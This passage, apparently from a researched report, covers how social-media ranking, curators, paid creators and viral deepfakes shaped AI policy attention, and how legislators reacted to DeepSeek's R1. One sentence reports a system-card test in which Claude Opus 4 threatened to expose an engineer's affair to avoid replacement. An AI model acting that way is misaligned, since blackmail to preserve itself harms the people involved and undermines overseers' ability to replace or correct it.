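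The ranked feed favoured posts that were already popular. Its posts had 13,212 likes on average, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. A few very popular posts inflate both averages, but the gap between the medians is proportionally larger, at 933 likes against 40. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one. Entertainment accounts had a larger share of the ranked feed (52%, against 42% in the chronological feed), as did political activists (27% against 21.5%).

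Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one also moved some users' opinions on policy priorities and current events in a conservative direction. The shift was small, at 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index, and occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. People who switched the other way didn't change their opinions. As an explanation, Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. They caution that people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the study didn't measure.

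The study covered politics, not AI news, and X has since rebuilt the ranking around Grok, but the results may still apply in two ways. When a new AI model is in the news, a user of the ranked feed probably sees fewer newspaper reports about it and more comments from popular accounts. And a staffer who follows an account that posts excitedly about AI after seeing one viral post will keep seeing that account's posts, even in a chronological feed.

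For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order, without being told which feed each had come from. The ranked posts expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked post would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological posts. The ranked posts also expressed more anxiety (0.23), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24).

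When asked whether they wished to see posts like each one, users rated the ranked posts only slightly higher overall than the chronological ones (0.06), and the ranked political posts lower (−0.18). The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and each comparison captured a single moment. Milli and colleagues didn't analyse posts about AI separately. Still, such posts often express anxiety, or anger at companies or regulators, and a ranking that favours those emotions would tend to place them above a dry account of test results.

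Replies may explain some of the gap between what users say they want and what their feeds show them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of 715 American users, such as caring for others or keeping to tradition, with the values expressed in posts in their feeds in the autumn of 2024. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the ranking promoted tended to go against them (−0.15). People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but their replies showed hardly any such pattern, which suggests that many people reply to argue. Twitter's 2023 ranking code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

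If this holds for AI, experts who reply to a foolish claim about a new model can help spread it. The evidence for this mechanism is thin, since Epstein and colleagues observed only 961 reactions from 149 people and didn't test cause and effect. X may also have weakened the mechanism since then. According to Mick, X now labels posts that try to provoke replies and may no longer rank them higher for the replies they are predicted to get.

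### Whose posts about AI and jobs travel furthest

*Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) compared ten accounts that are optimistic about AI and work, including those of Sam Altman and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with ten accounts of journalists and critics who write about AI's harms to workers. Each post's amplification score was its likes, plus twice its reposts, plus 1.5 times its quotes.

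| Sample, May 2026 | Posts | Median score, optimistic | Median score, critical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by keyword | 392 | 1.75 | 3 | 0.57 |
| From the chosen accounts | 96 | 1,483 | 220.5 | 6.73 |
| Both methods, with more posts from the accounts | 763 | 172.25 | 16 | 10.77 |

The keyword sample showed no significant difference. Bose attributes this to spam, irony and other noise in keyword searches. The result could also mean that optimism has no advantage among ordinary users, and that the gap appears only when the sample includes some of the most famous people in technology.

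The ratio of 10.77 is particularly hard to interpret. If the combined sample kept all the keyword posts, the chosen accounts supplied about 54% of its optimistic posts but 44% of its critical ones. The optimistic median would then fall among posts by well-known people and the critical median among posts by everyone else, which could produce a large ratio even if X treated both sides alike.

A bigger problem is that the optimistic accounts had about nine times as many followers as the critical ones, averaging 6.7 million against 725,000. Bose adjusts for this by dividing each score by the logarithm of the follower count, which reduces the optimists' lead in average scores only from 3.12 to 2.69. But the logarithms of the two follower averages differ by only about 17%, so the adjustment removes very little of the difference in audience. Dividing by the follower counts themselves would reverse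 the result, with the critics getting about three times as many reactions per follower. The critics' average of 725,000 is exactly the follower count listed for one of them, the technology journalist Trung Phan, which suggests that nearly all the critical posts in that sample were his. Posts on Reddit, where readers vote within communities, showed no significant difference between the two sides.

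The paper is therefore weak evidence that X's software favors good news about AI. It does illustrate how much more attention company leaders get than their critics, whatever the reason, so someone who judges opinion on AI from the feed will see the leaders' views more often.

### Accounts that choose research papers

Other large accounts became influential by selecting research. Far more machine-learning papers come out each day than anyone can read, and two accounts on X, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, built large followings by posting a few of them with a short summary or clip. *Tweets to Citations* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 8,000 papers that these accounts shared between December 2018 and October 2023 with unshared papers that were similar in features such as publication year, venue and topic. The median citation count of the shared papers was two to three times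 that of the unshared papers.

This could be because the posts brought the papers readers, or because the two curators were good at spotting papers that would have done well anyway. Matching on year and topic can't fully separate these explanations, since two papers on the same topic can differ greatly in quality. An experiment outside machine learning supports the second explanation. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (2024), a group of life scientists with large followings repeatedly took five papers from the same journal and month and tweeted one at random. Three years later, the tweeted papers had no detectable citation advantage over the others. The effect may be larger in machine learning, which moves faster and relies more on X. An account can also determine which result people discuss this week without changing how often researchers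 cite it later.

The best-known people in AI also have different worries from the public. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides et al., 2025) compared the views of 330 American adults with interviews with the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential figures in AI. The public feared AI getting out of control, while the people on the list emphasised regulation. *Time*'s editors chose these 100 people for their achievements, not their reach on social media, and 43 were founders or chief executives. A policymaker who follows such people will learn a lot about AI, but some of that information will come from people who sell it.

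### How safety researchers hear of advances

AI safety researchers also rely on others to select their news, but they have more ways to check it. X is usually the fastest source. When a company releases a model, its staff post charts and demonstrations there, and outsiders post their first successes and failures within hours. Longer arguments appear on forums such as LessWrong, which is also a kind of ranked feed. It orders posts by age and readers' votes, and gives more weight to the votes of established members. Detailed analysis ranks well there because readers vote for it, but so can views the community already holds.

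Newsletters such as Mowshowitz's collect the week's posts and papers for people who can't follow them all. Podcasts let researchers and company leaders explain their reasoning at length, though usually without the supporting data.

The most useful public documents are often system cards, the reports that companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks. They cover capabilities that are hard to show on a screen, including hacking and long autonomous work. They can run to more than a hundred pages, so most people see them as screenshots. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 described many tests, but the most widely shared was a staged scenario in which the model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. This was a real finding about the model's behaviour, but it gave readers little information about how fast capabilities were advancing.

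Some researchers also know people inside the laboratories, who see new models months before the public does. Some of this knowledge enters public debate through informal reports, such as those from Anthropic staff that Cotra mentions. Such reports can be the earliest sign of a real change, but outsiders can't check them, and the staff may be unusually enthusiastic about their own work. These channels also repeat material from one another, so a researcher who hears the same result from a post, a newsletter, a podcast and a friend may think four sources have confirmed it when all four rely on one chart.

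Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose interviews have a wide audience among AI researchers, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason he changed his forecast was AI's rapid advance in mathematics, which few people could watch.

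Technical progress can become widely known without a good video, but it helps to have a well-known problem and a trusted person to explain why the result matters. Mathematics has almost no visual appeal, and most people cannot tell a brilliant proof from a wrong one by looking at it. But famous problems have names, people know that experts have failed to solve them, and a computer can often check the answer. Patel's audience can therefore grasp that something important has happened without following the argument. By contrast, a flaw in server software rarely has a name that people knew before someone found it, and companies often have to keep the details secret until they have fixed it.

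### Paid messages

Some creators receive money for their posts about AI. Groups worried about the technology's dangers fund videos and other material for a general audience. The Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator, for example, supports creators who explain AI and its risks. Political groups backed by the AI industry also pay creators. The best known, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign that November. These sums cover many kinds of political work, so they don't show how much went to creators or which side pays them more.

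Paying creators affects which opinions appear often and with good production, even when a message is true and the creator already held that opinion. Viewers may not know about the payment. American consumer-protection rules require creators to disclose when a company pays them to recommend a product, but federal election rules don't require them to disclose when a political group pays them for an opinion about AI policy.

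Ranked feeds make it harder to notice when a creator was paid for a post. According to X's notes, a separate part of its software adds the advertisements X sells, while paid posts by creators are considered for the feed like any others. Likes, replies and shares raise their score, and followers can repost them without any sign of who paid. Studies of the feed don't identify these posts either. Milli and colleagues left out promoted tweets, but they had no way to recognise a paid opinion posted from a personal account.

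## Generated images and video, and the laws against deepfakes

Feeds that reward quick reactions should favour generated images and video over most other signs of AI progress, because anyone can judge a picture at once. Between January 2024 and January 2026, huge audiences saw such images or clips in three episodes, and each became an argument for legislation. A fourth case, which began at a Texas high school in 2023, led to a federal law. If deepfakes drew attention away from less visible risks, we would expect many laws on deepfakes, few on hacking or autonomous agents, and some sign that work on the first had displaced work on the others. There are far more laws on deepfakes, but evidence of displacement is much harder to find.

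### The Taylor Swift images and the DEFIANCE Act

On January 24, 2024, an account on X posted sexually explicit AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift. NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* reports that the images drew over 27 million views and 260,000 likes in 19 hours, before X suspended the account. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* gives a higher count for a single post, with more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts, and The Star's *Outrage over deepfake porn images of Taylor Swift* (2024) gives 47 million views. One person can view a post several times, so the audience was smaller than any of these figures, though still very large.

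Officials reacted within two days. The White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, called the images alarming and said platforms should enforce their own rules (Sink, 2024, *White House deplores ‘alarming’ sexually-explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift*). The White House also wanted Congress to consider legislation. X blocked searches for Swift's name for a few days and announced plans to hire a hundred moderators. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that this came just before X's executives were to appear at a Senate hearing on child safety.

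On January 30, less than a week after the images appeared, Senator Dick Durbin and three colleagues from both parties introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people depicted in sexually explicit deepfakes sue those responsible. The senators had a model in a 2022 law that gave people a similar right over real images, as Robertson (2024) explained in The Verge. A victims' group had also helped draft the bill, according to *The DEFIANCE Act, a bill to address and prevent nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (Sexual Violence Prevention Association, 2024). Six days is little time for that kind of collaboration, so work on the bill had probably begun before the images spread. The sponsors' summary, *DEFIANCE Act of 2024* (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, 2024), mentions Swift only as an example. The viral images may have affected the bill's timing more than its content.

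The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act unanimously in 2024 and again on January 13, 2026, but it still isn't law. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), the current version sets damages at $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and labelling the image as fake is no defence. In the House, the bill has nearly 60 co-sponsors from both parties but had not received a vote by late November.

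The bill seems to be stalled because one of its sponsors is Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a possible presidential candidate. Four people who worked on it told Politico that Republican leaders were holding it back to deny her a victory, according to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026). They spoke anonymously and wanted the bill to pass, so they gave only one side's account. But the chair of the House Judiciary Committee, Jim Jordan, confirmed that no committee action was planned, though he called the bill very important. Paris Hilton, who has said that more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on November 17 to ask for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Unless the House acts before this Congress ends, the sponsors will have to start again.

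### The Take It Down Act

The federal law that did pass, the Take It Down Act, began with a case little known outside one Texas town. On October 2, 2023, 14-year-old Elliston Berry woke to messages from a friend saying someone had used AI to make ordinary photographs of her look like nudes. Within a day, edited pictures of nine girls were circulating at her high school, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Berry's mother tried for months to get Snapchat to remove the images, then contacted the office of Senator Ted Cruz, whose staff drafted the law.

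The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or generated, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms* (Chow, 2025) describes how it got through Congress. In December 2024, its supporters first attached it to a spending deal, which collapsed after Elon Musk and Donald Trump urged lawmakers to reject the deal. Cruz became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee in January. His office won over Snapchat and Meta, partly because the bill didn't change Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in February 2025, and a few weeks later Melania Trump began to campaign for it. The House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19.

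Critics warned that people could use the removal rule to suppress lawful speech, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was too weak to enforce it. Enforcement began a year after the signing, when the platforms' deadline to set up a removal process passed. The FTC (2026) reports that its chairman had written to 15 companies beforehand, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their obligations. It also warned 12 sites offering "nudify" tools and threatened fines of up to $53,088 per offence, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*.

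The bill associated with Taylor Swift is stuck, while Cruz's bill, which began with a constituent's request for help, is in force. This fits the 2019 poll of congressional staff, who rated constituents' visits far above social media posts. The Swift images may still have helped Cruz's bill by making the problem familiar to everyone who had to vote on it. However, a powerful sponsor, the companies' support and the first lady's campaign explain the different outcomes better than view counts do.

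### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with matching sound, on September 30, 2025. It came with an app in which people could put themselves and consenting friends into invented scenes. The app had over a million downloads in its first five days, and its clips spread to every other large platform. Many showed dead celebrities and historical figures. In October OpenAI stopped users from generating videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained. It also tightened its rules on depicting living people after the actor Bryan Cranston found his likeness in clips he had not agreed to. OpenAI joined the actors' union in endorsing the NO FAKES Act.

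Senators had introduced that bill before Sora 2 existed, mainly in response to cloned voices in music and film. It would create the first federal right over AI-generated replicas of a person's voice and likeness, and platforms could be liable for up to $750,000 per work. According to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee scheduled a vote on it for June 2026, almost nine months after the app's release. Sora 2 gave the bill's supporters a vivid example and a new corporate ally, but it did not lead to quick legislation.

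### The Grok images

Around the start of 2026, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot built into the platform, to alter photographs of women and girls to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results as public replies, so each request also showed the feature to other users. According to Techdirt, Musk drew more attention to the trend by having Grok put him in a bikini, and later said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

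Thousands of these images spread, and governments responded within weeks. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on January 12 under the Online Safety Act. Parliament had made it an offence the year before to create intimate images without consent, and ministers now brought that offence into force. The European Commission opened proceedings on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large platforms. The US Senate responded to the uproar by passing the DEFIANCE Act for the second time, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026). American police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, and victims have sued xAI.

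Each of these measures relied on a law or bill that predated the images. As with the Swift images, the viral episode sped up work already under way.

### Counting the laws

The table shows the main steps in American law on each subject.

| Year | Deepfakes | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | California and Texas enact their first laws on election deepfakes | No laws |
| 2024 | Election-deepfake laws begin to spread to most states; the Senate passes the DEFIANCE Act | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for large models |
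| 2025 | The Take It Down Act becomes law | California and New York enact safety laws for frontier developers |
| 2026 | 48 states have laws on sexual deepfakes and 31 on election deepfakes | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan release a federal draft |

The figure of 48 comes from Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026), which lists only Ohio and New Mexico as exceptions. The figure of 31 is a June count by the National Conference of State Legislatures, reported in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). By the end of 2025, only two states had laws specifically for frontier model developers. Even with ten more such laws in 2026, far more states would have laws on deepfakes.

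The gap is real, but the numbers are easy to misread. Because there are only 50 states, at least 29 must be on both the list of 48 and the list of 31. Curi and Deehan (2026), in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*, counted 29 states with rules on AI in political advertisements, two months after the legislatures' conference had counted 31 with election-deepfake laws. The number hadn't necessarily fallen, because a rule on advertisements isn't quite the same as a law on election deepfakes.

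Counts of bills are even less reliable. Sponsors often introduce the same text in both chambers, and again in the next session if it fails, so one proposal can appear four times. If a bill punishes sexual deepfakes, requires labels on generated content and restricts chatbots, a tracker may count it under all three topics or only one. Some "deepfake laws" only add a few words about generated images to an older law on child abuse material. Totals for all AI laws are too broad to measure deepfake legislation. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in state AI laws from one in 2016 to over 131 by 2024, but this figure covers everything from hiring software to government purchasing.

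The number of laws also doesn't show how much each one does. Of the 31 states with election-deepfake laws, 28 require only disclosure, so in many of them a fabricated video can keep circulating if it is labeled. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Nearly every leading American developer does business in California, so that one state can regulate most of the industry, whereas a Texas law criminalizing deepfakes does little for a victim in Ohio. Each state legislature therefore has a reason to write its own deepfake law, but not its own frontier law.

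Legislators have less need to write new laws against hacking, because breaking into someone else's computer is already a crime, whatever software the intruder uses. Much of what governments do about AI-enabled hacking is testing, briefings and defensive work by agencies, which a count of bills doesn't include. Official attention to the subject grew sharply in 2026, while the states were still passing deepfake laws.

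Legislators have also taken up subjects with little visual appeal. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). California's legislature passed bills that year on automated firing decisions, health care, independent audits and AI developers, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). In *Congress's AI bill pile-up*, Constantin (2026) found a similar mixture in the federal bills from about ten days in July, almost none of which were likely to pass. They covered cancer research, tax fraud, border surveillance, chatbots, content labels and data centres.

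### Which harms the news and state committees discuss

News coverage concentrates less on deepfakes than lawmaking does. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and used a language model to identify and classify the harms described in them. Of these articles, 16,312 from 27 countries reported at least one harm, and an article could count in several categories.

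| Harms reported | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% |
| – of which economic, such as lost jobs | 25.3% |
| – of which deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including sexual images and child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
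| Environmental | 1.9% |

Deepfakes fall into several of these categories. A fake video of a candidate counts as deception, a cloned voice can count as a violation of privacy, and the Swift images count under content safety. If every article about deception or content safety concerned deepfakes, and no article covered both, deepfakes would account for about 27% of the articles, only slightly more than economic harm. The true share is probably lower, because both categories also include text, such as false stories and instructions for making weapons, though some articles about cloned voices, counted under privacy, would add to it.

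The study's results don't show how much of the coverage concerned hacking. The language model sorted some categories too poorly to be useful, including security failures, so the researchers left them out. They also couldn't retrieve most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls. Each category's share of coverage measures what journalists wrote, not what people read, and a deepfake of a pop star may reach more readers than fifty articles on discrimination in hiring.

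Committees that advise state governments show a clearer gap. Migineishvili and colleagues compared the risks mentioned in the 18 reports that such committees had published with those in 65 research documents from a catalogue of AI risks.

| Risk | Research documents | Committee reports |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 50% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
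| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Worse performance for some groups | 17% | 50% |

The committees seem to have favoured harms that had already happened to people over those that experts were predicting, whether or not the harms were visible. They mentioned disinformation and fraud about as often as researchers did, while only three of the 18 reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. A focus on visible harms could explain that pattern, but the committees also discussed opaque systems and unequal performance much more than researchers did, and neither can be shown in a striking video.

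The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the research documents were in the catalogue for listing risks, while many committees wanted to know how their state could benefit from AI. Nearly all the reports also date from 2025 or earlier, before the recent jump in AI's hacking ability, so the omission was easier to defend then than it would be now. The choice of experts may also have mattered. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry and only three from civic groups.

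### Why laws on deepfakes pass more easily

A legislator who believed that hacking was the greater danger could still have voted for every deepfake law, because deepfakes were already hurting people who could describe what had happened to them. Berry and another victim, Francesca Mani, testified at a Senate hearing in Texas and spent hours talking to congressional offices. Legislators who listened to them didn't need a view on where AI was heading. Hacked companies often prefer to keep quiet, and future disasters don't yet have victims who can testify.

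The chatbot bills suggest that an identifiable victim, especially a child, moves legislators more than pictures do, though pictures can make such victims easier to notice. Conversations with a chatbot are only text, but they still drew legislators' attention. In September 2025, parents whose children had died after long exchanges with chatbots testified before a Senate subcommittee, and many of the bills that followed concern safeguards for minors.

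A deepfake law is also easier to write. It forbids a specific act, and legislators could copy much of it from laws on real intimate images. A law on frontier models has to specify which models it covers, what their developers must do and how to prevent harms that nobody has seen yet. Opponents can attack each of these choices. Snapchat and Meta supported the Take It Down Act, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 before California's governor vetoed it.

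Bipartisan agreement also mattered. Supporters of the Take It Down Act ranged from the conservative American Principles Project to the progressive group Public Citizen, and it passed by a vote of 409 to 2. We can infer almost nothing from the vote about what members believed about AI, because those who expected rapid progress and those who thought AI was mostly hype voted the same way.

Deepfake bills could still take up limited legislative time that might otherwise go to frontier models. A spokesperson for Cruz told Chow that the biggest challenge with many such bills is getting priority and floor time. But Chow's account of the act's passage mentions no AI safety bill that was displaced by it, and the opposition to SB 1047 would have been just as strong without deepfakes. Deepfakes may even have made legislators more willing to consider other risks. García Martínez credits them with making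 British parliamentarians more receptive to warnings about extinction.

### Priorities or a sense of speed

Three of the four cases were weak evidence of how fast AI was advancing. People had been making sexual deepfakes since 2017, and neither the classmate who targeted Berry nor the users of Grok needed the best model of the day. Free apps had made the technology easy to use, and X had let millions of people use it by replying to a post. These were changes in access, so a legislator who mistook the large number of Grok images for a technical breakthrough would have overestimated how much AI advanced that month.

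Officials mostly didn't describe the images as a sign of AI progress. Jean-Pierre talked about platforms enforcing their rules, and the sponsors of the DEFIANCE Act talked about the harm to victims. The sponsors did describe the volume of explicit AI images as growing "exponentially", according to Robertson, but the number of images can double without any improvement in AI if twice as many people use the same tool.

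Sora 2's clips were visibly better than those of a year earlier, and the added sound made them more convincing. People who watched them could see how quickly video generation was improving, but would have been wrong to assume that other AI capabilities were advancing at the same rate. Most of the public debate about Sora 2, however, was about who owns a face or a voice, a question that would arise even if the technology stopped improving.

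The episodes therefore probably changed what legislators wanted to act on first. It is unknown whether they also changed how fast policymakers thought AI was advancing, because nobody seems to have asked the same policymakers before and after an episode.

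## DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025

Unlike the deepfake episodes, the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, led legislators to comment publicly on how fast AI was advancing, or at least on how quickly China was catching up with the United States. They made most of these comments at least a week after the release, and a month after DeepSeek had published the cost figure that caused much of the alarm.

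Few politicians seem to have noticed V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, when it came out in December 2024. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models, and cost $5.576 million to train. V3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developers of the best American models keep theirs private.

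DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had released the first models of this kind the previous September, but R1 had open weights, and DeepSeek offered it in a free app.

### From X to the Senate floor

People on X were arguing about R1 before the stock market reacted. On January 24 the entrepreneur Neal Khosla called DeepSeek a Chinese state operation that was "faking the cost". Two days later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment", referring to the Soviet satellite that beat the United States into space in 1957. Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, reproduces both posts and notes that DeepSeek's app had by then reached the top of the App Store charts.

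On Monday, January 27, the chipmaker Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17%, cutting its market value by $589 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Investors feared that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed far fewer of them.

The same day, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told colleagues that "today's announcement from China" had been called AI's Sputnik moment, according to the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), although R1 had been out for a week and the main news that day was the fall in share prices. This is about as close as the public record comes to showing a viral post reach a legislator, but Schumer may have picked up the phrase from the press, since Hetzner's article appeared in Fortune that morning.

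Schumer returned to the subject on Tuesday. In the Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, his only evidence that China "is catching up" is the chatbot's low cost and its App Store rank. The rank reflects downloads, and neither the cost nor the rank measures what the model can do.

Trump was more cautious about DeepSeek than the headlines suggested. *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (DW, 2025) took its title from his speech to House Republicans in Miami on Monday evening. The official transcript, *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (Trump administration, 2025), includes the "wake-up call" remark. But Trump also said that he had been reading about a cheaper Chinese method for a couple of days and that "nobody really knows" whether the story was true. If it was, he considered it good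 news, because American companies could get the same results for less money. Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune that DeepSeek appeared to have blindsided the administration, which had just announced a $500 billion private plan for AI infrastructure.

Other Republicans disagreed about how worried to be. House Speaker Mike Johnson said China was trying to get ahead in AI, "as you've seen the last day or so", in remarks collected by the law firm Mintz (2025). Senator Mike Rounds thought the country was "on the right track", according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*. Rounds also worried that DeepSeek had distilled American models, meaning it had trained its own model on their answers. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was evidence of this, according to the consultancy FGS Global (2025). If Sacks was right, R1 was cheap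 partly because of other companies' spending.

Within days, members of Congress called for tighter export controls on chips. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, who led the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to the national security adviser on January 30, according to the committee's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025). They wanted the government to consider restricting Nvidia's H20, according to BusinessWorld's *Lawmakers urge Trump to consider new curbs on Nvidia chips*. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley called DeepSeek "an export control failure" and blamed loopholes that corporate lobbyists had won, according to the Washington Post's *Senators urge tougher chip controls to stymie Chinese AI advance* (2025).

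Senators from both parties also introduced bills to ban DeepSeek from federal devices and networks, and to stop contractors from using it in government work. In August, seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Department whether apps like DeepSeek were sending Americans' data to China's military, BusinessWorld reported. These measures deal with data security, so a legislator could support them while believing that R1 was years behind. The requests about chips depended much more on how capable R1 seemed and on what it had cost.

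### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying the number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) by an assumed rent of $2 each. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules.

| Stage of V3's training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
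| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training on answers and reasoning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |

DeepSeek used 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which took 3.7 days on its cluster of 2,048 chips. The main training took about 55 days.

Directly below this calculation, the technical report states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total covers only chip rent, so it also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the cluster. If each chip cost $30,000 (an assumption for illustration), the cluster's 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, or 11 times the published figure.

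The figure wasn't the cost of R1, either, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. V3's final training stage also used reasoning that DeepSeek had distilled from an R1-series model, and the 5,000 chip-hours for that stage presumably don't include the computing time used to develop that model.

Within these limits, the number is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard training-cost formulas to V3's published size and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Other developers have since trained models on a similar scale. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million hours on the more powerful H100 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, and about 1.4 million for Olmo 3.1, a smaller model. Khosla's accusation that DeepSeek faked its costs therefore has little support. The more common mistake was comparing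 the rental cost of one training run with an American AI company's entire budget.

### The existing trend in costs

Comparing one training run with another is fairer, but the dates matter. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, contrasts V3's $5.6 million with estimates of $50–100 million for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. Training costs had been falling throughout that time. In an essay in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. Over 21 months that makes a factor of

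$$4^{21/12} \approx 11.3$$

which would bring GPT-4's cost down to between $4.4 million and $8.8 million. V3's cost is inside that range. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and had a reason to make its achievement sound ordinary, but even a threefold annual fall would give $7–15 million. V3 was also clearly better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek did somewhat better than the trend.

DeepSeek looks more impressive when compared with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Llama needed 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips and performed no better than V3. That is 11 times as many hours as V3 needed, though Llama came out only five months earlier. Most of the difference probably comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which divides the model into many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters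 (weights) but uses only 37 billion at a time, while Llama uses all 405 billion, also 11 times as many. DeepSeek used this design very well but did not invent it.

R1 thus looked like a leap mainly to people who hadn't followed the fall in costs, much as GPT-5 looked like a stall to many people that August.

### How wrong was the alarm?

Three beliefs spread that week: that China had caught up, that frontier models had become cheap, and that export controls had failed.

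The belief that China had caught up was wrong, because R1 was about four months behind OpenAI's models. R1 scores 139.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scores 142.7. The best models were improving by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's trend data, so the 3.4-point gap equals about three months of progress, and o1 had already been out for a month when R1 was released. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and puts R1 130 days behind, counting back to September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

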